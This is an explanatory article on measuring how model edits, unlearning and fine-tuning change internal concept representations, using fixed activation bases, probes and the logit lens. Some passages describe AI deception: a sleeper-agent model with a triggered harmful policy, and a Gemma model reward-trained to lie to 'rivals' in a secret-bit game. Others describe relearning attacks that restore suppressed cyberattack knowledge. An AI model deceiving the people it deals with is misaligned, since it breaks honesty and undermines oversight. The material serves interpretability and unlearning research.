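# Tracking a concept through model edits with fixed activation bases and the logit lens

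## Activations, model edits and three meanings of "stored"

Developers often change a language model after its first training to correct a fact, stop it from giving dangerous instructions, or fine-tune it for a narrower job. These changes alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and may also alter how the model represents a concept internally. The model's answers alone can't show what happened to the concept, because a model can stop producing an answer that its internal vectors still contain.

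Researchers use two measurements that take little compute to look further inside the model. In the first, they fit a set of directions to the internal vectors of the model before the edit (the original model), then measure the edited model along the same directions. In the second, the logit lens, they use the model's output matrix to turn the vectors at each layer into words. Both measurements read activations, so this section starts with how a model computes them.

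### From a prompt to a next word

A language model splits a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Much of this research uses GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. For example, "Tower" has one activation at layer 10 and another at layer 11, and "of" has its own at layer 11.

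A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and mₗ that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network). The running total at each position is the residual stream. Attention computes a weighted mix of the vectors at earlier positions, and it is the only part that carries information from one position to another; the MLP works on each position separately. In the example the model has to produce its answer at "of", while the name of the tower ends several tokens earlier. Whatever the model retrieves about the tower at "Tower" must therefore travel to "of" through attention.

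After the last layer, normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, as it also does to the layers' inputs. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), then gives every token a score. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the normalised vector at "of" had only three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the rows were (1.5, 0, 1) for "Paris" and (0.5, 0.5, 1) for "Rome". The scores would be 3 and 1.5, and if these were the only two words in the vocabulary, "Paris" would get a probability of 82%. Changing the last number in the vector from 0 to 4 would be a large change, but it would raise both scores by 4. "Paris" would still get 82%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores.

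If an edit adds a large component in an unrelated direction, normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector, so the score of "Paris" can fall even though the edit itself did not change the component that favours it.

### What an edit changes

The narrowest kind of edit rewrites a few matrices by formula. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, treats the second matrix of one MLP as a lookup table. A key vector that represents the subject goes in, and a value vector that represents properties of the subject comes out. To relocate the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first computes a key k, the average of the MLP's internal activations over a set of short texts that end in the tower's name. It then searches, by ordinary optimisation, for a value v that makes the model predict "Rome" when v stands in for that MLP's output. Only the last step has a closed form:

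Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here W is the old matrix, Ŵ is the new one, and C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes how keys usually vary. Ŵk is exactly v. For any other key x, Ŵx differs from Wx by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, which is small when x has little in common with k. So at the edited layer, every change to the residual stream is a multiple of the vector Λ, whatever the prompt and position. The layers above take the changed vector as input, and the changes in their outputs can point in any direction.

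The edit also affects prompts that differ from the sentence used to make it. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. Meng and colleagues also found that an edited GPT-J responded to a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower with directions to Rome.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends this to thousands of facts and spreads each one over a range of MLP layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that editing one layer shifts the activations of all later ones, so MEMIT must work upwards one layer at a time, recomputing its keys and what remains to be written after every update. Because of the same shift, even a small edit can change a readout taken many layers above it.

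Developers usually make a model unlearn material by training it further, using a forget set of material to suppress and a retain set of material to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examines the main methods. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the forget-set answers as responses to avoid, and SimNPO is a simplified version of it. All three act on the probabilities of output tokens, so any internal change that lowers the targeted probabilities can meet their objective, including one confined to the last few layers. RMU (representation misdirection unlearning) instead moves the activations for forget-set text away from their original values, at layers the developer chooses.

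Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target a particular concept, so its effect on any given concept is a by-product. Full fine-tuning retrains every weight. *LoRA* (2021) describes a common version that uses less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them in each layer, so each weight matrix changes only by the pair's low-rank product. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. Activations can still change in many directions, because many layers receive an update and each nonlinear layer transforms the changes from the layers below.

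### What counts as a concept

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Work on edited models needs something more concrete. Researchers choose a fact (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris), a topic (virology) or a trait (a habit of flattering the user), and represent it with two groups of prompts that ideally differ only in that concept. Subtracting the mean activation of one group from that of the other gives a direction for the concept.

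Such directions can work surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful policy that a trigger switches on. The experimenters built a direction from pairs in which a human asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. Although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC (the chance that a triggered input scores above an untriggered one) of over 99%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. High accuracy was therefore weak evidence that this direction stood for danger. In practice, a concept is whatever differs between the two groups of prompts,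 so if the Paris prompts also happen to be longer, the direction partly measures length.

### Decodable, used, written

People discussing model editing often say that a fact is stored at some layer L. This can mean that the concept is *decodable* at L, so that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can read it from the activations there. It can mean that the model *uses* those activations to produce its output, so that changing them changes the answer. Or it can mean that the weights of layer L *write* the concept into the residual stream.

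The residual stream makes these meanings easy to confuse. An early layer's output stays in the running total until a later layer cancels it, so a concept written at layer 5 may still be decodable at layer 40 even if no weight in between helped produce it.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced a real case of this, using about 1,200 factual queries that GPT-2 answers correctly. They decoded the activation at the last token of the subject's name into vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 included Marvel, Ultron, armor, Tony and Stark. To find out where such words came from, they zeroed the MLP contributions at that position for ten consecutive layers at a time. Zeroing early MLPs cut the share of subject-related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less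 than 30%. This suggests that early MLPs write most of the subject-related information into the activation.

A query asks for only one of these attributes, however. In 68.2% of the queries at least one attention layer, usually in the upper part of the model, delivered to the last position an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer. Back at the subject's position that word had an average rank of about 1,000, so attention was picking it out from many candidates. If the prompt asks who published Iron Man, "armor" is decodable at layer 40, has no obvious part in the answer, and owes its presence mostly to weights far below. Whether layer 40 "stores" it depends entirely on which meaning one has in mind. (The decoding itself is approximate, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and least reliable in early layers.)

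*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an exact example of information that can be decoded from a network but isn't used by it. A toy network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j from the hidden layer without error, but the hidden value that holds it doesn't affect the output.

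In a large model nobody can inspect the output weights and see this at a glance, so researchers intervene. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the copied activation carries something that the model uses. (Causal tracing, with which Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME, is a variant, and its value for deciding where to edit is in dispute.)

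*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between probing and patching results in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a layer has no effect on the prediction.

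*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions, to split language model activations on a true-or-false task into features. It ranked the features by how heavily a probe weighted them, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's true/false margin. Many of the features that the probe relied on did not drive the model's answer, though a smaller group influenced both the probe and the answer.

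### Removed, moved or blocked

If an edited model no longer outputs "Paris", the edit may have removed the concept, blocked it or moved it. A removed concept is absent from every layer's activations, and only new training could restore it. A blocked concept is still where it was, but the later layers no longer turn it into output. A moved concept lies in other directions or other layers, so the model may still output "Paris" even though a readout fitted to the old directions shows a loss.

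The three-number example above is a case of blocking. The last number could differ between prompts about Paris and prompts about Rome, but the difference would not show in any output, because the number adds the same amount to every score. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε measure how far a step along some direction departs from adding an equal amount to all scores. Under their assumptions about noise, the information about the concept that reaches the output through this direction is at most ε² times the variance of the concept's signal along it. When ε is zero, none of that information reaches the output, however much the activation holds. This proves that blocking is possible, but finding out whether training produces it takes experiments.

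Some evidence suggests that an answer can remain in a model's activations after unlearning. After NPO unlearning, LLaMA2-7B answered "2004" when asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. A decoder trained on the activations at layer 28, three layers before the last, returned the correct year, 2005. After SimNPO, the model answered "2000", and the decoder again returned 2005. This is only one question, and the decoder was trained on other forget-set answers, so it may supply some of the information it appears to recover. But the researchers also found recoverable material across three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of news articles, 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set restored much of the suppressed knowledge for all the existing unlearning methods they compared.

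*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning and found that their cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and dropped sharply only after that. The paper concludes that the knowledge stays largely intact inside the model. This is plausible, but cosine similarity is an insensitive test of it. If a fact accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, deleting the fact completely still leaves a similarity of 0.995.

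A moved concept is harder to recognise than a blocked one. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the directions that represent some features, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature introduced by fine-tuning from one that the model now represents differently. The usual unlearning terms have no category for a rotated concept. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, separates suppression of behaviour, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting, in which the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. A rotated concept would easily be mistaken for a weakened one. If its direction turns by 60 degrees and its strength stays the same, a measurement along the old direction falls by half, as it would if the edit had erased half of the concept. A change in either readout after an edit could therefore mean that the concept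 was removed, moved, or kept but blocked from the output.

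## Fitting a basis once and projecting edited activations onto it

Researchers have to measure how far and in which directions an edit moved the activations before they can tell whether it removed a concept or moved it. They need coordinate axes that stay the same before and after the edit. A basis is a set of axes, or directions in activation space, and each layer has its own. A fixed basis comes from the original model and is reused unchanged on every edited model, while a refitted basis comes from an edited model's own activations and so differs for each one.

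### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and the token positions to read.
2. Run the prompts through the original model and record the activations at those positions in every layer.
3. For each layer, compute the mean of the recorded activations and subtract it.
4. Fit k directions to the centred activations of each layer and scale every direction to length 1.
5. Save the means and the directions, and leave them alone from then on.
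6. Run the same prompts through each edited model, subtract the saved mean and project the result onto the saved directions.

For one activation, the last step is

z = Vᵀ(h − μ)

where h is the activation (a vector of d numbers), μ is the saved mean for that layer, and V is a matrix whose k columns are the saved directions. Each number in z is a coordinate, the signed length of the centred activation's projection on one direction.

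Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure with Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They record the model's MLP activations on the forget set, extract the directions of greatest variance, and track how the activations move along each direction during unlearning and then during a relearning attack (brief further training meant to restore the unlearned knowledge).

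The prompts have to be identical because different words produce different activations even when the weights are the same. If the researcher reads activations from each model's own answer, the comparison mixes the effects of the edit and the wording. Token positions also have to be chosen carefully. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the model predicts its next word there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that counting back from the end is less safe because the marker that opens the assistant's turn takes up more tokens in some chat formats than in others. This can affect an edited model if its fine-tuning introduced a new format.

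If the edit has moved every activation by the same amount, subtracting the edited model's own mean in the last step cancels the whole movement, and the coordinates show no change.

### A worked case and the captured share

Suppose an edit changes an activation from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2), and the basis consists of the first two axes. With a saved mean of (2, 1, 0), the coordinates go from (2, 0) to (−1, 0). The full shift is (−3, 0, 2), so the coordinates include the change of −3 on the first axis but not the change of 2 on the third.

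The captured share is the fraction of the squared change that lies inside the basis:

captured share = ‖VᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², with Δ = h(edited) − h(original)

The mean cancels because it is the same in both terms. Here the squared length of the shift is 9 + 0 + 4 = 13, and the basis captures 9/13 of it, or 69%.

Much of that would be expected by chance, since two random directions in three dimensions capture two thirds of a shift on average. In general, k random directions in d dimensions capture an average of k/d. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 16 random directions would capture about 0.4%. Capturing 69% with 16 directions in that model would be strong evidence that the edit acts mostly within the basis.

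Any report of how much of an activation a basis captures should include a comparison with random directions, which takes very little extra work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) makes this comparison. It measures the fraction of each evaluation prompt's activation that lies within the leading components of the training data, for example the first 16 or 128, and relates it to a measure of how the activations changed. The relation was much weaker with the same number of random directions.

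The formula assumes that the directions are at right angles. Directions for separately chosen concepts usually aren't, so the captured share can exceed 100%. If one direction lies along the first axis and another is 60 degrees away, a shift of (1, 0) has coordinates 1 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 1.25. Orthogonalising the directions first removes the problem.

Xiao and colleagues use a related measure, the change ratio, which divides the absolute movement along one component by the sum of the absolute movements along all components. In the worked case, the first axis has a change ratio of 3/5, or 60%, but holds 69% of the squared change.

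With many prompts, the squares must be summed across prompts before dividing. Averaging the shifts first would let opposite shifts cancel, since +3 on one prompt and −3 on another average to zero.

A large shift inside the basis doesn't prove that the concept has changed. Suppose prompts about Paris have a coordinate of 2 on some direction and comparison prompts have −2, and an edit lowers both by 3, to −1 and −5. A probe with its threshold at zero would now put all the prompts in the comparison group. But the gap between the groups is still 4, and a new threshold would separate them as well as the old one did. Tracking a concept therefore requires both groups of prompts, and the gap between them is usually more informative than the position of either.

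### Three ways to choose the directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The other two methods need one class of prompts with the concept and one without. The difference of class means subtracts one class's mean activation from the other's, as in the previous section, and scales the result to length 1. The weights of a linear probe give the direction along which its score rises fastest.

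These methods can give very different directions on the same data. Take activations with two numbers and two classes of equal size, whose means differ by (2, 1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Now suppose an edit removes the difference between the classes in the first number and leaves the difference in the second, so the means differ by (0, 1). Projecting onto a direction fitted before the edit gives these gaps between the classes:

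| Direction fitted on the original model | Angle from the first axis | Gap before | Gap after | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 6° | 2.10 | 0.11 | 95% |
| Difference of class means | 27° | 2.24 | 0.45 | 80% |
| Probe weights (ideal linear classifier) | 83° | 1.24 | 0.99 | 20% |

All three calculations are correct. The edit removed most of the distance between the classes, but the second number is so much less noisy that a classifier could rely mainly on it both before and after the edit. Anyone who reports that "the concept fell by 80%" therefore has to say which kind of direction the number came from.

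The top principal components miss features that vary little across activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on two datasets in sequence and found that a linear probe could tell from the activations which dataset the model had seen more recently. The first principal component explained less than 7% of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than 30%. In the plane of the first two components, the activations for the two datasets overlapped completely. Projecting onto a fixed basis of those two components would not have revealed an edit that erased the signal.

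Barez and colleagues add that principal components must be orthogonal, whereas the features a network uses often correlate or overlap. They cite benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts, and judge that PCA generally does worse than simple methods that use labels.

But leading components can matter to behaviour. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) rescales the part of each activation that lies along a few of them. Shrinking that part made three models less honest and more sycophantic, and enlarging it had the opposite effect. The study computed its components from differences between activations, which probably helps, because subtraction removes much of the variation unrelated to the concept.

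A difference of class means depends heavily on the sentence pairs used to compute it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used 17 concepts with about 250 sentence pairs each, and human raters checked a sample. For 14 concepts, most of the pairs passed this check. For moral valence, causation and deception, many of the "concept-absent" sentences instead expressed the opposite of the concept. A direction built from such pairs runs from one opposite to the other, and a sentence with no moral content might fall anywhere between them. No separation score would reveal this problem, because opposites are easy to separate. In an earlier version of the corpus, about 72% of the data exfiltration pairs had their labels swapped.

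The method also gives only one direction per contrast, which suits a concept that is either present or absent. A fact with many possible values, such as the city a landmark is in, needs several contrasts.

Probe weights depend on what best predicts the labels in the training data. In the example above, the probe puts most of its weight on the less noisy number. If two labels agree on every training example, the data doesn't determine which one the probe has learned. For a named concept, the difference of class means is a sensible default because its link to the prompts is easy to inspect. Principal components are better for describing the edit as a whole.

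### Why each layer needs its own basis

One basis is unlikely to serve every layer, even though all layers add to the same residual stream, because the distribution of variance changes from layer to layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first principal component holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, before any layer has run, 21% at layer 1 and more than 90% in layers 3 to 7. Its share is 64% after the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stays near 4 or 5% throughout, so the dominant direction comes from training.

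At layer 4, a basis of two principal components is close to a basis of one, because the second component holds less than 1% of the variance. Movement along the first component can therefore outweigh everything else in the captured share. The drop from 64% to 6% also shows that a basis fitted before the final normalisation describes activations after it poorly.

The directions of individual concepts change with depth too. Henry measured this in 29 models. At each layer, he defined a concept's direction as the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the final token of each sentence. He divided each model's depth into segments around the layers where the classes were furthest apart relative to their spread, and compared the concept's direction in the first and last layers of a segment. The average absolute cosine across all 493 model-concept pairs was 0.285, which corresponds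 to an angle of about 73 degrees. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

At a cosine of 0.285, using the direction from the start of such a segment to read a concept at its end would shrink the measured gap between the classes to 28.5% of its true size, even in an unedited model. Moving even one layer can matter. For segments that ended before the model's last layer, the direction at the end had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later.

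Part of any such difference is sampling error, because two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly. To measure this error, Henry split each concept's pairs in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and computed the cosine between the two estimates. It averaged 0.970 across seven models, which is the noise floor. If the direction had not changed between layers, the cosine between layers should also be roughly 0.970, but it was 0.285.

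Henry acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair. He measured the floor at the layer where the classes were best separated, and directions at the start of a segment are noisier. In an eighth model, gemma-2-2b, the floor was only 0.760. The average of 0.285 also depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since short segments leave less room for change. But the largest change between neighbouring layers hardly depends on segment length. On average it lowered the cosine to 0.62, a change that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

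The floor depends on the number of prompts, and a rough calculation shows how strongly. Assume that the noise is independent across sentences. Two estimates from n pairs each then have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + 2/(nS²))

where S is the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. A floor of 0.970 with 125 pairs in each half implies S ≈ 0.72. With the same separation but only 10 pairs in each half, the floor would be about 0.72, or 44 degrees of apparent rotation from noise alone. Studies of edited models often have few prompts about the edited fact, so this is a practical concern.

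Any comparison between an original direction and a refitted one needs the same check. A cosine of 0.75 between them would be good evidence of rotation if the floor were 0.97, but no evidence if it were 0.76. A fixed basis still has sampling error, but the error is the same for every model, so it can't produce a difference between two models with the same activations.

### Why refitting can mislead

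If we refit the basis after an edit because the concept may have moved, the new coordinates can differ from the old ones either because the activations changed or because the fit changed, and we can't tell which from the coordinates alone.

With principal components, the fit can change dramatically after a tiny edit. Suppose that in the original model two directions have variances of 1.01 and 1.00 and are uncorrelated. The first principal component is then the first axis. An edit introduces a small covariance of 0.02, giving the matrix

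[[1.01, 0.02], [0.02, 1.00]]

The angle θ of the new first component satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02 / (1.01 − 1.00) = 4, so the component turns by 38 degrees. If the first variance had been 2.00, the gap between the variances would have been 1.00 instead of 0.01, and the same small edit would have given tan 2θ = 0.04 and turned the component by about 1 degree.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result in linear algebra, makes this general. As *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, its bound on the rotation grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation and shrinks in proportion to the gap between eigenvalues (here, the variances along the components). *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) provides a version that needs only the gap in the original matrix. For the first component it is

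sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where ‖E‖ is the size of the change in the covariance matrix and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest original variances. In the example ‖E‖ is 0.02. With a gap of 1.00 the bound is 0.04, which allows a turn of at most 2.3 degrees. With a gap of 0.01 the bound is 4, which rules out nothing because a sine never exceeds 1.

*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) proves a better bound for perturbations unrelated to the original matrix. That condition suits random noise better than a targeted edit, whose effects may well follow directions the model already uses.

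Close variances are common beyond the first few components, where the variances form a long tail of small values. Refitting can also swap two components there, or reverse one, since a component and its negative fit the data equally well. A coordinate that goes from 3 to −3 after refitting may have changed only because the sign is arbitrary.

This argument against comparing refitted components one by one doesn't rule out comparing the spaces they span. In the example, the two components span the same plane before and after the edit, so a captured share computed with both would not change. Spaces are usually compared using principal angles. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes these for weight matrices by multiplying the transposed old basis by the new one, taking the singular values of the product, and converting each to an angle with the arccosine. Applied to activation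 bases, the same calculation gives zero degrees for two bases of the same space, however much the individual components have turned within it.

The first component may be arbitrary even when the basis is fixed. If its variance is close to the second component's, another sample of prompts might have produced quite a different direction. Projecting every model onto the same basis is enough to compare them, but not to name the direction.

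Jayabahu demonstrates a different difficulty with refitted probes, using a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. He then trained probes to read the true bit from the final layer, using only ally trials. He trained one probe on a reference instruction and froze it, then trained a new one for each of the other 14.

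He then scored the probes on rival trials by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Across the 14 instructions, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen probe from 0.875 to 1.000. The two disagreed most on one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that instruction correctly, so the usual validation did not reveal the difference.

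The labels explain the refitted probe's low score. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on those trials may track either. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a score of 0.080 for reading the truth is a score of 0.920 for reading the answer the model should give. Someone who saw only the refitted probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, although the frozen probe could still read it from the same activations.

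Jayabahu writes, "A frozen direction is not automatically the better measurement." As a counterexample, he took directions trained on the game with a stated bit and applied them to a variant in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that he had trained with rewards, the frozen readout fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. He recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side. He didn't test how much the first result depends on the reference instruction, and a different instruction might have produced a less stable probe.

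The 14-instruction comparison used identical weights, so it shows how much refitting alone can distort a comparison. It provides little evidence about how well a frozen probe works after an edit, and edits can make frozen directions fail.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments suggests that the training data matters more than whether the researcher refits. He fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. A probe trained on that model's ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, while one trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the better labels may not explain the whole difference. But both probes were refitted on the edited model, so refitting alone can't account for the gap. A researcher who refits should therefore include prompts that distinguish the concept from its likely stand-ins.

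### Fitting on all the models together

A compromise is to fit one basis to the combined activations of the original and edited models, then project each model's activations onto it. This gives all the models the same axes, and the basis can still include a direction that appears only in an edited model's activations.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* does this with three versions of a model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on invented facts about fictitious authors, and that fine-tuned version after unlearning some of those facts. For each layer and language, the researchers scaled every activation on the forget set to length 1, fitted PCA to all three models' activations together, and kept two components. The base and unlearned models' activations formed separate clusters from the earliest layers on, which suggests that unlearning had not undone the fine-tuning. For English questions,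 the fine-tuned and unlearned models' activations were often in the same broad cluster, though the two activations for any single question were some distance apart.

Scaling activations to length 1 can make an unchanged coordinate appear to change. In the earlier worked case, (4, 1, 0) becomes (0.97, 0.24, 0) and (1, 1, 2) becomes (0.41, 0.41, 0.82). The second coordinate, which the edit did not change, appears to rise from 0.24 to 0.41, and the captured share of the first two axes falls from 69% to 34%. Scaling is reasonable when only the direction of an activation matters, but coordinates from scaled and unscaled activations can't be compared.

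A more serious drawback of joint fitting is that the edit influences the basis used to measure it. Suppose the original activations in the worked case have variances of 2, 1 and 0.1 along the three axes, and the edit adds (−3, 0, 2) to every one of them. PCA on the original model alone selects the first two axes, which capture 69% of the shift. PCA on equal numbers of original and edited activations tilts the first component towards the shift, because the distance between the two models now counts as variance. The two leading joint components capture 96%. A high captured share in a joint basis is therefore no evidence that an edit moves activations along the original model's main directions.

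The basis also depends on which models are in the pool, so adding another edited model changes the coordinates of all the models already measured.

For these reasons, joint bases work better for pictures than for measurements, and both studies here use them that way. The multilingual study supplements its two-component plots with distances between the models' activations, since two components show only the largest variation. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* stacks the activations of five models and plots them on two shared components, but it measures each model's drift as the distance between its mean activation and the original model's, using every dimension.

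## What fixed bases have shown about unlearning, fine-tuning and repeated edits

Most of the work that reuses a basis from the original model concerns unlearning. Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can train it a little further, and the suppressed knowledge often comes back. If researchers measure activations along the same directions before unlearning, after it, and after the further training, they can see which parts of the change the further training undid.

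### Which changes relearning reverses

Xiao and colleagues made these measurements on Llama-3.1-8B. Their forget set had 203 questions from WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. Each question came with three short statements of the relevant facts. They read the MLP output at every token in all 32 layers and kept the original model's full set of principal components instead of the top few. The components therefore capture all of the change by construction, and the measurement can only show how the change is distributed among them.

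The change ratio from the previous section gives each component's share of the total movement. A second measure, the recovery ratio, shows how much of the movement along a component v relearning reverses:

recovery ratio = (h(unlearned) − h(relearned)) · v / (h(unlearned) − h(original)) · v

The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning returns the coordinate to its original value and 0 if it leaves the coordinate where unlearning put it. In the worked case from the previous section, an edit moved an activation from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2). Suppose relearning then moves it to (3.7, 1, 1.6). The recovery ratio is (1 − 3.7)/(1 − 4) = 0.9 on the first axis and (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 0) = 0.2 on the third.

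The second axis has no recovery ratio because the edit didn't move it, so the denominator is zero. When an edit barely moves a component, a small unrelated change can produce a large ratio. For example, if unlearning moves a coordinate by 0.01 and relearning then moves it by 0.02 for an unrelated reason, the recovery ratio is 200% or −200%, depending on the direction. Unlearning moves low-variance components least, so their recovery ratios are the least reliable.

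Xiao and colleagues unlearned the forget set by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make more errors on it. Most of the resulting movement was along a few high-variance components. When they then retrained the model on part of the forget set, these components often recovered by more than 90%, while the low-variance components recovered much less. The same pattern appeared with NPO, RMU, and MLP Breaking, a method that pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original value. It also held when they fitted the components on only a quarter of the forget set, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one method or sample.

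### How much follows from variance alone

Xiao and colleagues also derive both results from the variances of the components. According to their first theorem, the expected squared movement along a component during unlearning is roughly proportional to its variance. A component with 100 times the variance of another should therefore move about 10 times as far, but its activations were also spread 10 times as widely before the edit. Measured in standard deviations, the two components move about equally far, so a high change ratio doesn't mean unlearning targeted the component.

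The second theorem concerns relearning:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If one component has recovered by 90%, a component with a tenth of its variance should have recovered by 21%, and one with a hundredth by about 2%. To reach 90%, they would need 10 and 100 times as many steps.

The formula has no term for cybersecurity, so a component that tracked sentence length would recover as fast as one of equal variance that carried facts about malware. Recovery of 90% along a component is therefore no evidence that the component holds cybersecurity knowledge.

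The derivation treats training as a series of small steps and makes a strong simplifying assumption that a step on one example shifts the activations of all other examples by the same vector. Taken literally, this rules out selective forgetting, because the activations for prompts about malware and prompts about cooking would shift together and the gap between them would never change. The theorems are better read as an explanation of the overall pattern than as a model of how a particular fact disappears.

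Interventions provide better evidence that the distinction matters for knowledge. Xiao and colleagues designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. This steers training towards changes in the remaining, low-variance directions. They added MCU to RMU and MLP Breaking, with and without CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the weight updates.

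To test each combination, they unlearned the whole forget set, retrained the model on 80% of it, and scored the model on the other 20%. The score is the average probability of the correct answer, so guessing among four options gives 25%. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | Without MCU: after unlearning | Without MCU: after relearning | With MCU: after unlearning | With MCU: after relearning |
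|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone barely helps, lowering the score after relearning by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. The held-out part contains only about 41 questions, so one question going from certainly wrong to certainly right would change the score by 2.4 points. Adding MCU to CIR lowers the score by a further 7.2 points for RMU and 5.6 for MLP Breaking. CIR alone lowers the score much more with MLP Breaking, from 55.8% to 37.2%.

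Sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes the result of training less sensitive to small weight changes, worked better than MCU on this dataset. It brought MLP Breaking with CIR down to 28.5% after relearning, compared with 31.6% for MCU. With the same base method, MCU did better on a biology set and a set of dated historical events.

Part of MCU's apparent benefit comes from weaker initial forgetting. With RMU and CIR, MCU cuts the rise in the score during relearning from 22.5 points to 11.6, but it also leaves the model with a higher score before relearning. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared versions of MLP Breaking with CIR that scored about the same after unlearning, 23.6% without MCU and 23.9% with it. After relearning, the version without MCU scored 38.9% and the version with it scored 32.6%, so weaker initial forgetting doesn't explain all of the benefit.

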